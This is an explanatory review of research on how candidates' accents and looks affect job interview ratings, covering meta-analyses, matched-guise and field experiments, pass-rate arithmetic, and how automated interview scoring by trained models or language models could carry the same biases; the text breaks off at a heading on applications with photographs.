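# Accent and appearance bias in interview ratings and how it can reach automated interview scoring

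## What is being rated in a job interview, and when is the rating biased?

Accent and appearance bias in job interviews is the tendency of interviewers to rate candidates differently because of how they sound or look, even when their answers are equally good. Psychologists have mostly studied it in human interviewers, but employers now also ask many candidates to record their answers and use software to score the recordings. That software may learn from human interviewers' ratings, rely on a faulty transcript, or apply other associations learned in training. Judging whether either kind of rating is biased requires knowing what an interview rating is for and what would make it unfair.

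### What the rating is for

An interview rating is a forecast of how well a candidate would do the job. The employer cannot watch them do it, so it asks questions and scores the answers. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014), a review of the research, defines the interview as people asking someone questions orally and evaluating the answers to make an employment decision. This definition covers telephone and video interviews, including recordings that somebody watches later, but not written questions.

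In an unstructured interview, the questions may change from one candidate to the next, and the interviewer marks an overall impression without needing a fixed scale. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and all the answers are marked on the same scale. *Structured Interviews* (2008), a U.S. Office of Personnel Management guide for federal agencies, explains how to build one. Experienced staff choose which of the job's required skills to assess, typically four to six, and write questions for each. For interpersonal skills, the question might be about a time the candidate dealt with someone hostile or distressed. The same staff then write sample answers showing how employees at each skill level would respond. Interviewers compare each candidate's answers with these samples and give a mark, for instance from 1 ("awareness") to 5 ("expert").

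Most interviews fall between the two. Levashina and colleagues list fifteen components of structure, such as taking notes and rating each answer separately. The 104 interviews they analysed from the research literature had about six of these on average. Video interviews had fewer (4.3) than face-to-face ones (6.5).

Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones, but still not well. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation between interview ratings and later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that ratings and performance have in common, which is about 18% for structured interviews and under 4% for unstructured ones. Even in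 structured interviews, then, more than four fifths of the variation in ratings is unrelated to later job performance. Much of that is presumably noise, but it leaves plenty of room for accent or appearance to affect ratings.

### Accent, dialect and looks

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, including its sounds, rhythm and melody. Hideg, Shen and Koval (2024) point out in *Hear, hear! A review of accent discrimination at work* that everyone has one. When people say someone "has an accent", they usually mean a non-standard one. The standard accent is the one a country treats as its norm, such as General American in the United States. Non-standard accents can be non-native, when speakers carry the intonation and pronunciation of their first language into a later one, or regional, when native speakers from one area sound different from those in another. Whether an accent counts as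 non-standard depends on where the speaker is, so a Sydney accent stands out in London but not in Sydney.

For interview scoring, it helps to separate accent from dialect, although Hideg and colleagues group regional accents with dialects. Dialects differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in sound. "I done it" is a dialect form in any accent, while a Glaswegian reading a bank's annual report aloud is speaking standard English in a Scottish accent. An accurate transcript preserves dialect but not accent, so accent can't directly affect the scores from software that uses only the text, though dialect can.

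Looks are harder to measure, since people's tastes differ. Researchers usually ask a panel of judges, who know nothing else about the candidates, to rate each face on a scale such as 1 to 7. The judges work independently, and the researchers average their ratings so that individual tastes partly cancel out. The researchers also check that the judges broadly agree, because an average of wildly different opinions would mean little. The score describes how one panel sees one photograph or video, so a different haircut or a panel from another country might change it.

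### When a difference is a bias

A rating is biased when candidates with equal job-relevant performance get different marks. This definition is hard to apply to two kinds of job.

In telephone support, callers have to understand the person who answers, so an interviewer who gives a lower mark to a candidate callers could not understand is correctly predicting job performance. But a candidate with a noticeable accent may still be clear, since listeners can often repeat every word of a speaker whose accent they noticed at once. An employer could check by asking people like its callers to write down what each candidate said. If they catch just as many words from two candidates, and the interviewer still gives the one with the non-standard accent a lower mark for the same answers, the rating is biased.

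Listening effort complicates this a little. Hideg and colleagues describe research in which non-standard speech takes more mental work to process, and some evidence that familiarity with an accent helps. If so, the interviewer's own strain is a poor guide. Callers who hear the accent every day may feel none, and it is the callers who matter. (Courts have their own tests of when an employer may count an accent.)

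Bias is harder to identify in the sales job. Suppose customers buy more from good-looking staff, and two candidates know the product and pitch it equally well. The better-looking one will probably bring in more money. If performance means revenue, an interviewer who prefers that candidate has made an accurate forecast. But if it means what the seller knows and does, the interviewer has repeated the customers' bias in the rating.

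The revenue reading is too broad. Hideg and colleagues cite an experiment in which Austrian consumers participated less in customer-service exchanges when the employee had a Serbian accent. On the revenue reading, an Austrian shop could mark down every applicant with a Serbian accent and call its ratings unbiased if its customers were prejudiced enough. It makes more sense to count only what the candidate knows and does, and to treat customers' tastes as a separate fact, which an employer may or may not be entitled to act on. Under this narrower reading, being understood still counts because a support call fails without it, but being liked for one's face or accent does not.

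### Holding the words fixed

A gap between two groups' average ratings proves little by itself, because in real hiring it is hard to show that two candidates performed equally. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues had two language models score interview transcripts from 100 people in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. The Indian transcripts got lower scores, but the two groups had given different answers. The Indian participants were also all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while the other group all had English as their first language and half were 30 or older. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for features such as sentence length and range of vocabulary, which makes bias more plausible but does not establish it.

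The same study also ran a better-controlled test that changed only the names in the Indian transcripts, to suggest a different gender, caste or region. The scores did not change significantly. Because the answers were identical, their quality cannot explain this result.

A matched-guise experiment applies this logic to sound and looks by keeping the words fixed and changing only the accent, voice or face, so that any difference in ratings comes from that change. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues introduced the method in Montreal around 1960. They played recordings of bilingual speakers in French and in English without telling listeners that they were hearing the same people in both languages. In a hiring version, one actor might record a script of interview answers twice, in a standard and a non-standard accent, and each rater would hear one recording. To test looks, the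 experimenter can keep the soundtrack and change the photograph shown with it.

The method has weaknesses. An actor may exaggerate an accent or sound less at ease in it. Some researchers therefore hire speakers who have the accents naturally, but their voices also differ in other ways, and averaging out those differences takes several speakers per accent. Raters in an experiment also know that their ratings won't decide whether anyone is hired, so they may be more or less careful than a real interviewer.

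### From Cohen's d to pass rates

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Suppose raters give the standard-accent recording 3.6 out of 5 on average and the non-standard one 3.2, and the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.8. Then d = (3.6 − 3.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

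A "medium" gap of half a standard deviation between two groups' average ratings can leave one group with less than half the other's pass rate, depending on where the employer sets the pass mark. This example assumes that ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that everyone faces the same pass mark. If the top 20% of the favoured group pass, the mark is 0.84 standard deviations above that group's average. It is 1.34 standard deviations above the other group's average, so only about 9% of that group pass. In general, if the pass mark is z standard deviations above the favoured group's average and the other group's average is d standard deviations lower, the other group's pass rate is 1 − Φ(z + d), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below x.

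The adverse impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by the pass rate of the group with the highest rate. Here it is 9/20, or 0.45. In US practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. If the employer instead passes the top half of the favoured group, 31% of the other group pass and the ratio is 0.62. The table gives the other group's pass rate, with the ratio in brackets, for three values of d.

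| Favoured group's pass rate | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% (0.84) | 31% (0.62) | 21% (0.42) |
| 20% | 15% (0.74) | 9% (0.45) | 5% (0.25) |
| 5% | 3.3% (0.65) | 1.6% (0.32) | 0.7% (0.14) |

The same difference in ratings does more harm when the employer is more selective. A "small" d of 0.2 stays above the 0.8 line when half of the favoured group pass, but falls below it when only a fifth do. Employers can be very selective. *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025), produced for the UK's Institute of Student Employers, found an average of 140 applications for each graduate vacancy. The table shows the effect of one interview rating if nothing else counted, though few firms choose on that rating alone.

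The same calculation applies to any rating gap, whether or not bias caused it. Sackett and colleagues report a d of 0.23 between White and Black candidates in structured interviews and 0.32 in unstructured ones. If a fifth of White candidates pass, the pass rate for Black candidates would be about 0.71 times the White rate in structured interviews and 0.61 times in unstructured ones. These gaps come from real candidates rather than matched-guise experiments, so they may combine bias with differences in the candidates' answers.

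### Three ways for software to score an interview

Automated scoring fits most easily with the asynchronous video interview, in which the candidate records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. In the study by Rao and colleagues, for example, candidates answered five questions on a web platform, with up to five minutes for each. An employer can have staff watch the recordings or have software score them in any of three ways.

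One way to build an automated interview scorer is to train a model to imitate human raters. People rate a large set of recorded interviews, and each rating becomes a training label, the answer the model has to reproduce. Software converts each recording into measurable features, such as words, vocal pitch, pauses or facial movements, and a statistical procedure finds the combination that best predicts the ratings. The model then predicts the rating those people would have given a new candidate. Its developers can count it a success if it agrees with the raters, whether or not the raters were right.

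Another method is to give a transcript to a general-purpose language model, which doesn't require the employer to supply marked interviews. Rao and colleagues transcribed the recordings with speech recognition and replaced names and places with placeholders. They then told the model to act as a recruiter and give marks from 1 to 5 for four qualities defined in the prompt, including hireability and storytelling. In its *Key findings*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that it found employers scoring transcripts of both in-person and video interviews. Its report, published in March 2026, drew on evidence from more than 30 employers, according to the lawyer Emily Carter (2026).

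The remaining way is to give the recording itself to a multimodal model, which can process sound, images or video as well as text, so accent and face reach the model directly. It is hard to tell from outside how many products work like this. The ICO found tools that evaluate the language, tone and content of candidates' speech to predict personality types, which suggests that some of them use sound, though it saw no employer using emotion detection. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 article from the US association of human resources professionals, describes systems that question candidates by chat, voice or video, but a system that interviews candidates aloud can still score only the transcript.

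### How common automated interviews are

Job seekers report being interviewed by AI much more often than employers report using it. In a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, 63% of 1,200 active job seekers in the United States had been interviewed by an AI, up 13 percentage points in six months (*63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 2026). *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) cites a survey by the testing company TestGorilla in which 21% of US organisations used generative AI for at least their initial interviews. Both companies sell hiring products.

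Lai and Hooley found that 52% of 124 student employers in the UK used recorded video interviews in 2024–25. Of those users, 73% had only people assess the interviews, 21% combined people with an automated system, and 3% relied wholly on AI.

These figures come from different countries and dates, but they need not conflict. Active job seekers apply to many employers, and one large employer can put thousands of them through the same system. According to SHRM's article, adoption has been strongest in this kind of high-volume hiring, for frontline and early-career jobs.

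## How much does an accent lower an interview rating, and why?

In experiments where candidates give the same answers, a non-standard accent lowers a candidate's rating by about half a standard deviation on average. Researchers agree much more on the size of this effect than on its cause. Interviewers may find accented speech hard to follow, or they may think less of people who speak that way, and most of the experiments have trouble separating these two explanations.

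### The size of the penalty

Three teams have pooled the experiments in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, combined 139 effects from 4,576 participants and found an accent penalty of d = 0.47. Their 27 studies came from six countries, and the accents included Dutch, Indian and Mexican English and Turkish German. Maindidze, Randall and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews*, found almost the same penalty, d = 0.46, from 41 effects and 7,596 participants.

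The other team, led by Niklas Schulte, pooled 22 studies with 3,615 raters. All of the studies compared candidates whose answers had the same content, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024), though some candidates differed in dialect as well as accent. The penalty was 0.51 for hireability, the rating closest to a hiring decision, compared with 0.70 for competence and 0.17 for warmth. Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more easily, made little difference to these figures.

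The three teams searched the same literature and must have counted many of the same experiments, so their agreement is a bit weaker as evidence than it looks. Still, if a penalty of this size carried over to real hiring, an employer that passes 20% of standard-accent candidates would pass only about 10% of equally good candidates with a non-standard accent.

That estimate uses the standard deviation from the experiments, which may not suit a real applicant pool. When everyone hears the same script, ratings vary mainly because raters differ. Real candidates also give better and worse answers, which spreads the ratings out and makes the same penalty smaller in standard deviations. For example, if an accent lowers ratings by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, d is 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.87, but 0.33 with a standard deviation of 1.2. But a single interviewer who sees every candidate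 is about equally strict with all of them, which narrows the spread. Which effect is larger depends on the employer.

### Where the meta-analyses disagree

Evidence is mixed on whether accents are penalised more in jobs that need a lot of talking. Spence and colleagues found a larger penalty in these jobs, but Maindidze and colleagues found no significant difference. Comparisons between separate experiments are weak evidence either way, because an experiment about a call-centre job may also have used different accents, scripts and raters from one about an accounting job.

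Changing the job within one experiment is more informative. In *The Effect of Foreign Accent on Employability*, Timming (2015) asked 223 people in the United States with managerial experience to rate the same voices for a customer-facing job and for one behind the scenes. Speakers with Chinese, Indian and Mexican accents were rated lower for the customer-facing job. This supports Spence and colleagues, although the managers may have been thinking about customers' prejudices rather than whether customers would understand the speakers.

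The teams also differ on regional accents. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Jessica Spence reports strong prejudice between candidates who differed by foreign accent and none between those who differed by regional accent. Her example of a regional difference is American against British English, which is a fairly weak test because British English has prestige in the United States. Timming found that British-accented candidates there did as well as Americans and sometimes better. He also cites a British experiment from 1981 in which received pronunciation, the traditional upper-class accent, earned higher employability ratings than regional British accents. American managers' ratings of British accents are therefore poor evidence of how British employers would rate regional ones. Maindidze and colleagues found that the type of accent made no significant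 difference.

Both meta-analyses found a larger accent penalty for women than for men. Maindidze and colleagues found this especially when most of the raters were women. Spence and colleagues found a penalty only for women, with men rated about the same whatever their accent.

*Assessing language-based discrimination in Australia* (2025), a study led by Ksenia Gnevsheva at the Australian National University (ANU), also found that speakers' backgrounds affected women's ratings but not men's. In the study, 153 listeners rated the employability of speakers from five backgrounds. Three groups had English as their first language and came from Anglo, Cantonese or Lebanese families; the other two had grown up speaking Mandarin or Russian. Among the women, Anglo speakers received the highest ratings and Russian speakers the lowest. According to ANU's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*,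 Anglo women scored above Anglo men, while women with non-Anglo accents scored below average with listeners of all ages.

The Australian study gives weaker evidence than a matched-guise experiment would. The researchers took their clips from sociolinguistic interviews, so the speakers said different things. ANU reports that there were 30 voices. If they were divided evenly, there were only three for each combination of background and sex, and one grating voice could lower the ratings of a group that small. The result also fits poorly with Maindidze and colleagues' finding about female raters, since the Australian women gave Mandarin and Russian speakers comparatively higher marks than the men did.

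To explain why an accent lowers women's ratings more than men's, Spence suggests that people expect women to be good communicators and mark them down when an accent seems to contradict this. But in an experiment by Hideg and colleagues, raters in Canada saw women with a Mandarin accent as warmer than women with a native accent, and considered them more hireable in feminine industries, though not in masculine ones. Men got no such benefit. An accent can therefore help a candidate when the stereotype associated with it suits the job, though that job is likely to be a lower-status one.

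### Effort or prejudice?

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a listener takes in speech. The fluency explanation is that an unfamiliar accent makes listening harder, and the interviewer holds the discomfort against the candidate or expects customers and colleagues to have the same trouble. The interviewer may do this without noticing. Hideg and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found factual statements less credible when a non-native speaker made them, and could only partly correct for this once they knew about the effect. If fluency is the cause, candidates who are harder to follow should get lower ratings, and two equally clear speakers should get the same rating wherever they come from.

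According to the prejudice explanation, an accent marks the candidate as an outsider, and the interviewer's beliefs or feelings about the candidate's group affect the rating. A candidate whom everyone understands perfectly could then still lose marks, and how many would depend on the group's standing.

At first sight, the meta-analyses suggest that prejudice explains the accent penalty better than difficulty understanding the candidate does. Spence reports that ratings of how easy candidates were to understand had no relation to hiring decisions, but judgements of their status did. The bias against accented candidates was larger the less competent and intelligent they seemed compared with the others. Maindidze and colleagues likewise found that stereotypes of accented candidates as less competent strongly predicted the penalty, while neither comprehensibility nor accent strength significantly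 affected it. Stereotypes about warmth mattered less.

There are two reasons for caution. First, experimenters tend to choose speakers whom raters can understand, so the effort of understanding them varies too little to show much effect on ratings. Timming, for example, excluded anyone whose accent was generally unintelligible, which helps isolate the effect of accent but removes the candidates for whom effort would matter most. Second, the link between ratings of competence and hiring is unsurprising, because "competent" and "worth hiring" are close to being the same judgement in an interview.

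Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026) found almost the reverse in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*. They had 192 people in Calgary listen to eight men give scripted answers to the question of what makes someone a good candidate. Four of the men spoke English as their first language and four spoke Spanish. On a 100-point scale, listeners rated the Spanish speakers about 7 points less employable, so men do not always escape the accent penalty. Ease of understanding predicted these ratings well, and a 10-point drop in ease went with a 4-point drop in employability. Once the researchers allowed for ease of understanding, how foreign a speaker sounded made no reliable difference.

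The average gap in ease between the two groups of speakers was about 22 points. At 4 points of employability for every 10 of ease, that gap would lower the Spanish speakers' employability ratings by nearly 9 points, more than enough to account for the whole penalty. But each listener gave both ratings, and reported ease is partly an opinion about the speaker. Someone who dislikes a speaker may well say he is hard to understand. Spence warns of this, since a complaint about clarity is more respectable than one about foreigners. Teló and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners who got good feedback on a test involving a heavily accented speaker later described the speaker as easier to follow.

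This may be why the results conflict. A meta-analysis can test whether penalties are larger in experiments with less comprehensible speakers, and individual listeners' dislikes largely average out in that comparison. Teló and colleagues compared ratings from individual listeners, where those dislikes still affect the results. Their correlation probably reflects both real effort and dislike, and the data can't show how much each contributes.

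Effort and prejudice can also combine. After rating the candidates, the Calgary listeners said how strongly they agreed that an accent reveals what a person is like and that speakers could get rid of theirs. Those who agreed more strongly marked candidates down more when they found them hard to understand, although the beliefs did not make the speech seem harder to follow. The effect explained only about 1% of the variation in employability ratings, and it needs to be replicated because the researchers found it in a further analysis of data they had already collected.

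### Paying employers to guess right

In most of these experiments, raters give their opinions and have no incentive to be accurate. For *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs*, Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues (2025) paid raters for accuracy and used AI to remove accents in a way that actors cannot.

The researchers recruited 522 people in the United States to act as workers. Each took two 15-question tests, one in mathematics and one verbal. The mathematics test covered arithmetic and algebra and used hardly any words, while the verbal test covered vocabulary and logic. The workers also read out a short paragraph about their tastes, such as whether they preferred coffee or tea. The researchers then chose 72 workers, half of them with a foreign accent, and balanced the accented and unaccented groups by sex and by ethnicity (Asian, Hispanic or White). They classed workers as accented if software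 made for learners of English scored their pronunciation or intonation below 90%.

The researchers then made two clips of each worker. In one, voice-conversion software replaced the worker's voice with a standard AI voice but kept the pronunciation, intonation and pace. This made the men's voices nearly identical in pitch and timbre, and likewise the women's, but preserved their accents. In the other, text-to-speech software read the same words in the same AI voice with a neutral American accent. This method avoids two weaknesses of the ordinary matched-guise experiment, because nobody has to imitate an accent and the effect of a pleasant natural voice can't be mistaken for the effect of an accent.

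Another 1,472 people, also recruited online, acted as employers. Each judged a series of workers on only one of the two skills and heard only one kind of clip. They saw the worker's age, sex, ethnicity and education, listened to the clip, and guessed how many of the 15 questions the worker had answered correctly. A closer guess gave them a better chance of winning a $4.20 bonus. They also stated the most they would pay to hire workers who would earn them 14 cents for every correct answer. A randomly drawn wage then decided whether the hire went ahead, a standard method that gives employers an incentive to state their true maximum.

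The researchers first calculated the gap between employers' guesses for accented and unaccented workers when the accents were audible. To isolate the effect of accent, they then subtracted the gap that remained when the software had removed the accents. This removes anything employers inferred from the written profile.

Hearing the accent lowered employers' guesses of workers' scores by 0.33 questions in mathematics and 0.66 in verbal skills, or 4.6% and 6.7% of the average scores. The lower mathematics guesses are hard to explain by the effort of understanding the accent, because the mathematics test required very little English, the employers knew this, and the clip was only about someone's taste in drinks and ice cream. The gap in mathematics was also much smaller, and not statistically significant, when the worker was Asian, which looks more like the effect of a stereotype than of difficulty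 in listening.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 589 of the employers. For some workers, employers saw how many of five particular questions from the 15-question test the worker had got right. The table compares the accented workers' actual scores with what employers were willing to pay.

| | Mathematics | Verbal skills |
|---|---|---|
| Actual shortfall in accented workers' average score | 0.92 questions | 0.81 questions |
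| Drop in employers' guesses from hearing the accent | 0.33 questions | 0.66 questions |
| Drop in pay offered, with no partial score shown | 3.0 cents | 7.2 cents |
| Drop in pay offered, with the partial score shown | none found | 10.2 cents |

When employers could see the partial score, the pay gap closed for mathematics but not for verbal skills. However, the mathematics estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out the original gap of 3 cents, and the gap in employers' guesses didn't shrink significantly for either skill. Employers seem to have given more weight to five sums than to accent when judging mathematics, but to have still treated accent as evidence of a person's vocabulary even when they could see a score from five vocabulary and logic questions.

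In the first experiment, employers offered accented workers less because of beliefs about their ability, not dislike. The employers' guesses about ability implied a pay gap of 3.1 cents for mathematics and 10.0 cents for verbal skills, and the gaps in their actual offers were statistically indistinguishable from these. Employers who simply disliked accented workers would have offered them less than those guesses justified. However, the employers had little opportunity to act on dislike, because they were buying a stranger's test result and would never share an office with the person. Taveras and colleagues accept that personal tastes could matter with longer contact.

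Taveras and colleagues think the employers' beliefs were mistaken, because the gap in guesses hardly changed when they adjusted for each worker's real score. But this adjustment can't separate a false belief from a true one. Suppose that accented workers did score half a point lower on average, and that employers, who could not see the scores, took exactly half a point off everyone with an accent. That deduction would be correct on average, but the half-point gap would remain after the adjustment because the guesses depended on accent and not on each worker's score.

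The accented workers did score lower on both tests, and the difference was larger than the drop in guesses caused by hearing the accent. With 36 workers in each group, those differences in scores may be partly or wholly chance, particularly in mathematics. The 10-cent verbal gap that remained after employers saw the partial score is not clearly an error, because it equals about 0.7 of a question, and the accented workers got 0.5 fewer right on the ten questions employers had not seen. The partial score would already have reflected part of that difference, so employers probably marked the accented workers down too much, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

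It was still biased treatment. An accented worker with 12 correct answers could expect a lower guess than an unaccented worker with 12, and being right about the average doesn't help the accented worker. But the experiment does change the likely remedy. If interviewers use accent to fill in what they don't know, good evidence of the candidate's skill should help, though for verbal skills it may take many more than five questions.

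### Hearing an accent in a face

Listeners sometimes report an accent that isn't there. In 1992 the researcher Donald Rubin played undergraduates the same recording of a native speaker of American English while they looked at a photograph. Some saw an Asian face, and others saw a white face of similar attractiveness. The students who saw the Asian face reported more of a foreign accent and did worse on a test of what they had heard.

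Kang and Rubin (2009), in *Reverse linguistic stereotyping*, named the effect in which a listener decides what group a speaker belongs to and then hears the speech as worse. In ordinary linguistic stereotyping, the listener judges the person by their speech, so a few words in a low-status accent can make someone seem less able. Kang and Rubin developed a procedure to measure how prone a listener is to reverse stereotyping, and proposed it for screening job interviewers, among others. Listeners' friendships with non-native speakers and the amount of language study they had done also predicted their ratings. In Okim Kang's later research, as NAU's *Making conversation* describes it, students who had had bad experiences with foreign teaching assistants were more likely to report trouble understanding. Non-native speakers were harsher judges than native speakers.

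Later experiments have not consistently found this effect. People shown a photograph beside a recording may guess the experiment's purpose. In one later set of experiments, American students rated single words that software had blended from a native and a Chinese-accented recording. Those who first saw a photograph of an Asian face reported more accent than those who first saw a white face, as in Rubin's experiment. But after the groups swapped photographs, those seeing the white face reported more accent, which is hard to explain if the face changes what people hear. Of the 24 participants, 19 had worked out the purpose. When video with moving lips replaced the photographs, only a small difference remained, and when Asian and white faces were shown in mixed order, there was no overall difference.

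The same researchers also tried a test that is hard to fake. After people hear a strongly accented word thirty times, a version between native and accented sounds more native to them than it did before. If an Asian face made a word sound accented, repeating an in-between word with that face should have the same after-effect, but it had none. The face seems to change how people interpret speech, not what they hear. The test used isolated words, though, and expectations have more time to influence an interviewer who listens for half an hour.

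Results from elsewhere are mixed. Korean students who saw an Asian face rated a native English speaker as less native-sounding and less intelligible, but a similar experiment with Japanese listeners found no effect. American listeners understood Mandarin-accented speech in background noise better when they saw an East Asian face than when they saw a white one. Prejudice would not predict that result, but perhaps faces lead people to expect a certain accent, which makes speech easier to understand when it matches the expectation and harder when it doesn't.

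A low mark for communication hurts a candidate whether the interviewer misheard or misjudged them, but the cause matters for fixing the problem, since an employer has a better chance of changing how interviewers interpret speech than how they hear it. The effect of an accent can also depend on the candidate's face. Hideg and colleagues describe an American experiment in which foreign accents made White and Black candidates seem less American to raters, which led to weaker hiring recommendations. This did not hold for Asian candidates, possibly because many raters already thought of them as foreign before they spoke. AI models that process face and voice together could in principle make a similar error.

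### From simulated interviews to real employers

Simulated interviews can give raters very little to judge. In Timming's experiment, each candidate spoke for about seven seconds, thanking the manager for their time and saying how exciting the job was. A manager who had to give candidates different marks on so little information could hardly avoid using the accent. A real interviewer has half an hour of answers, a CV and perhaps a colleague's opinion, all of which might reduce the accent's influence. In two studies that McGill University describes, a researcher named Mori also found that other qualities of the voice, such as how attractive or friendly it sounded, predicted perceived competence better than whether it had an accent.

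But simulations may also understate the problem. Schmaus (2018), in *Language-based discrimination and its role for ethnic inequalities in the educational system*, points out that most laboratory studies use students, who discriminate less in made-up hiring decisions than other people do. Participants also never have to work with the candidate, so those who would rather avoid foreign colleagues have no reason to act on that preference. Hiring experience doesn't seem to help much. Freie Universität Berlin reports that the meta-analysis found no evidence that human resources professionals were less biased than other raters. (A British study of legal recruiters was more encouraging.) Raters who spoke non-standard language themselves were no more lenient. Maindidze and colleagues also found that neither a study's rigour nor how it presented the interview made a significant difference, so the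 penalty probably doesn't come from a few badly designed experiments.

The best field evidence comes from a telephone experiment in Germany. Between October 2014 and October 2015, Schmaus and Kristen (2021) had callers respond to real job advertisements and ask whether the position was still open. Callers gave either a German or a Turkish name, and some who gave a Turkish name also spoke with a Turkish accent. The Turkish name alone did not lower the rate of positive replies, but the accent did. Employers were more likely to tell accented callers that they had already filled the job.

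These employers were deciding about real vacancies and could expect to meet the caller, so the main objection to laboratory studies does not apply. Schmaus and Kristen found no sign that the penalty arose because employers had trouble understanding the caller. In her account of the same experiment, Schmaus adds that the penalty did not depend on how much communication the job required. It was larger in regions with stronger anti-immigrant attitudes, and smaller in firms with a more standardised recruitment process, where an employer's personal tastes have less influence. These findings point to dislike, although the researchers could not entirely rule out that employers were guessing at ability or thinking of their customers.

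Taveras and colleagues' employers, by contrast, acted as if they only cared about test scores. Both results can be right, because one experiment offered a cash reward for judging ability correctly and involved no contact with the worker, while in the other the caller was a possible future colleague. A German study of landlords suggests that the effect of an accent can also depend on what people know about the caller. In *Ethnic Discrimination in the German Housing Market*, Horr, Hunkler and Kroneberg (2018) found the same pattern for housing as for jobs. A Turkish name alone made no significant difference over the telephone, but a Turkish name with an accent brought fewer invitations to view a flat. Mentioning steady employment compensated for this disadvantage, which would not have happened if landlords had been avoiding Turkish tenants purely out of dislike.

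Neither German study involved an interview. Accented callers whom employers turn away in the first minute never answer an interview question, and those who get through may face more open-minded employers or be stronger candidates. The telephone results are therefore good evidence that employers act on accents, but they can't confirm that an accent lowers a candidate's rating in a real interview by half a standard deviation.

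## How much do a candidate's looks change the rating?

Good looks raise a candidate's rating slightly less than a non-standard accent lowers it. In experiments, attractive candidates get ratings about a third of a standard deviation higher than equally qualified unattractive ones. Some economists think good-looking people are also a bit more able, which would make an interviewer who prefers them partly right.

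### The average across experiments

Hosoda, Stone-Romero and Coats (2003), in *The effects of physical attractiveness on job-related outcomes*, pooled the experiments and found d = 0.37 in favour of attractive people. With a gap of that size, an employer who passed 20% of attractive candidates would pass about 11% of equally qualified unattractive ones.

The figure covers several job-related outcomes, including performance appraisals, so it is not an estimate for interviews alone. It also compares attractive people with unattractive ones, usually using faces from near the two ends of the scale. Most candidates look fairly ordinary, and the gap between two of them would be smaller.

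Professionals were as biased as students, much as in the accent research. Raters who had a lot of job-relevant information were also as biased as those who had little, so a fuller CV doesn't seem to reduce the bias. *Are Good-Looking People More Employable?* (Ruffle and Shtudiner, 2010) describes a similar result from 1981. In that experiment, 244 psychology students rated candidates' specific qualifications before judging their overall suitability, and still preferred the attractive ones.

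The bias was larger when the same rater judged both attractive and unattractive candidates. Real interviewers usually see several people for a job, so 0.37 may understate their bias. But raters who see both kinds of face can also guess more easily what an experiment is about. The bias was also weaker in the later experiments, and even those are now more than twenty years old.

A newer meta-analysis, *The Beauty Bias and Leader Emergence* (Courtright, Thurgood and colleagues, 2025), found that attractive people are more often seen as leaders, mainly because others think them warm and, to a lesser extent, competent. Becoming the leader of a student project is very different from passing a job interview. But according to Utah State University's *Study Finds 'Beauty Bias' Shapes Who Gets Picked to Lead*, the bias is weaker in structured hiring and promotion than in informal settings, which suggests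 that interviews with fixed questions and scales would show less of it.

A non-standard accent lowers perceived competence far more than perceived warmth. If this holds in interviews, and looks mainly affect perceived warmth, looks should affect marks for interpersonal skills most, and accent should affect marks for ability most.

### Looks in real interviews

In 2009 Murray Barrick, Jonathan Shaffer and Sandra DeGrassi published a meta-analysis of how candidates present themselves in interviews, covering appearance, non-verbal behaviour and tactics such as self-promotion. Candidates with a better appearance got higher interview ratings, but appearance was less strongly related to supervisors' later ratings of their work. Self-presentation affected interview ratings most when the interviews were unstructured.

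Supervisors probably rely less on looks because they know more about the person (Tsai, Huang and Yu, 2012, *Investigating the unique predictability and boundary conditions of applicant physical attractiveness*). Voters seem to behave in the same way. Ruffle and Shtudiner cite a study of Finnish elections in which an extra standard deviation of beauty brought new candidates about 20% more votes but made no significant difference to incumbents, whom voters already knew. This fits with Hosoda and colleagues' finding about job information if supervisors learn things from watching an employee work for months that they couldn't learn from a longer file on a stranger. What a rater learns in an interview falls between the two.

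Barrick and colleagues could not separate the effect of good looks from that of good answers, because few of the studies they pooled had the necessary data. Tsai and colleagues tried to separate the two using 177 first-round interviews for real vacancies at 39 firms in Taiwan, for jobs ranging from sales representative to research engineer. Interviewers rated each candidate's paper qualifications before the interview. Afterwards they rated the candidate's looks, non-verbal behaviour, answers and suitability for the job.

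The quality of a candidate's answers affected the rating most, but looks also made a difference. Of two candidates with equally good qualifications and answers, one who was a standard deviation better-looking got a rating 0.28 standard deviations higher, or about 0.3 points on a six-point scale. Looks helped more in jobs with a lot of customer contact, but they also helped in jobs with little. Smiling, nodding and eye contact significantly predicted ratings only when the researchers didn't account for the quality of the answers, perhaps because candidates who nod and gesture well also tend to answer well.

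The main weakness is that the same interviewer gave all of a candidate's ratings. An interviewer who liked a candidate for other reasons might then have rated her as more attractive, which would exaggerate the effect of looks. But her looks might also have made her answers seem better, and adjusting for the answers would then hide part of the effect. The interviewers didn't distinguish sharply between looks and non-verbal behaviour (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.66), so the finding that only looks mattered is somewhat uncertain. The rating of looks also covered clothes and body shape as well as the face, so some of the advantage may have gone to candidates who dressed well.

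### Applications with photographs

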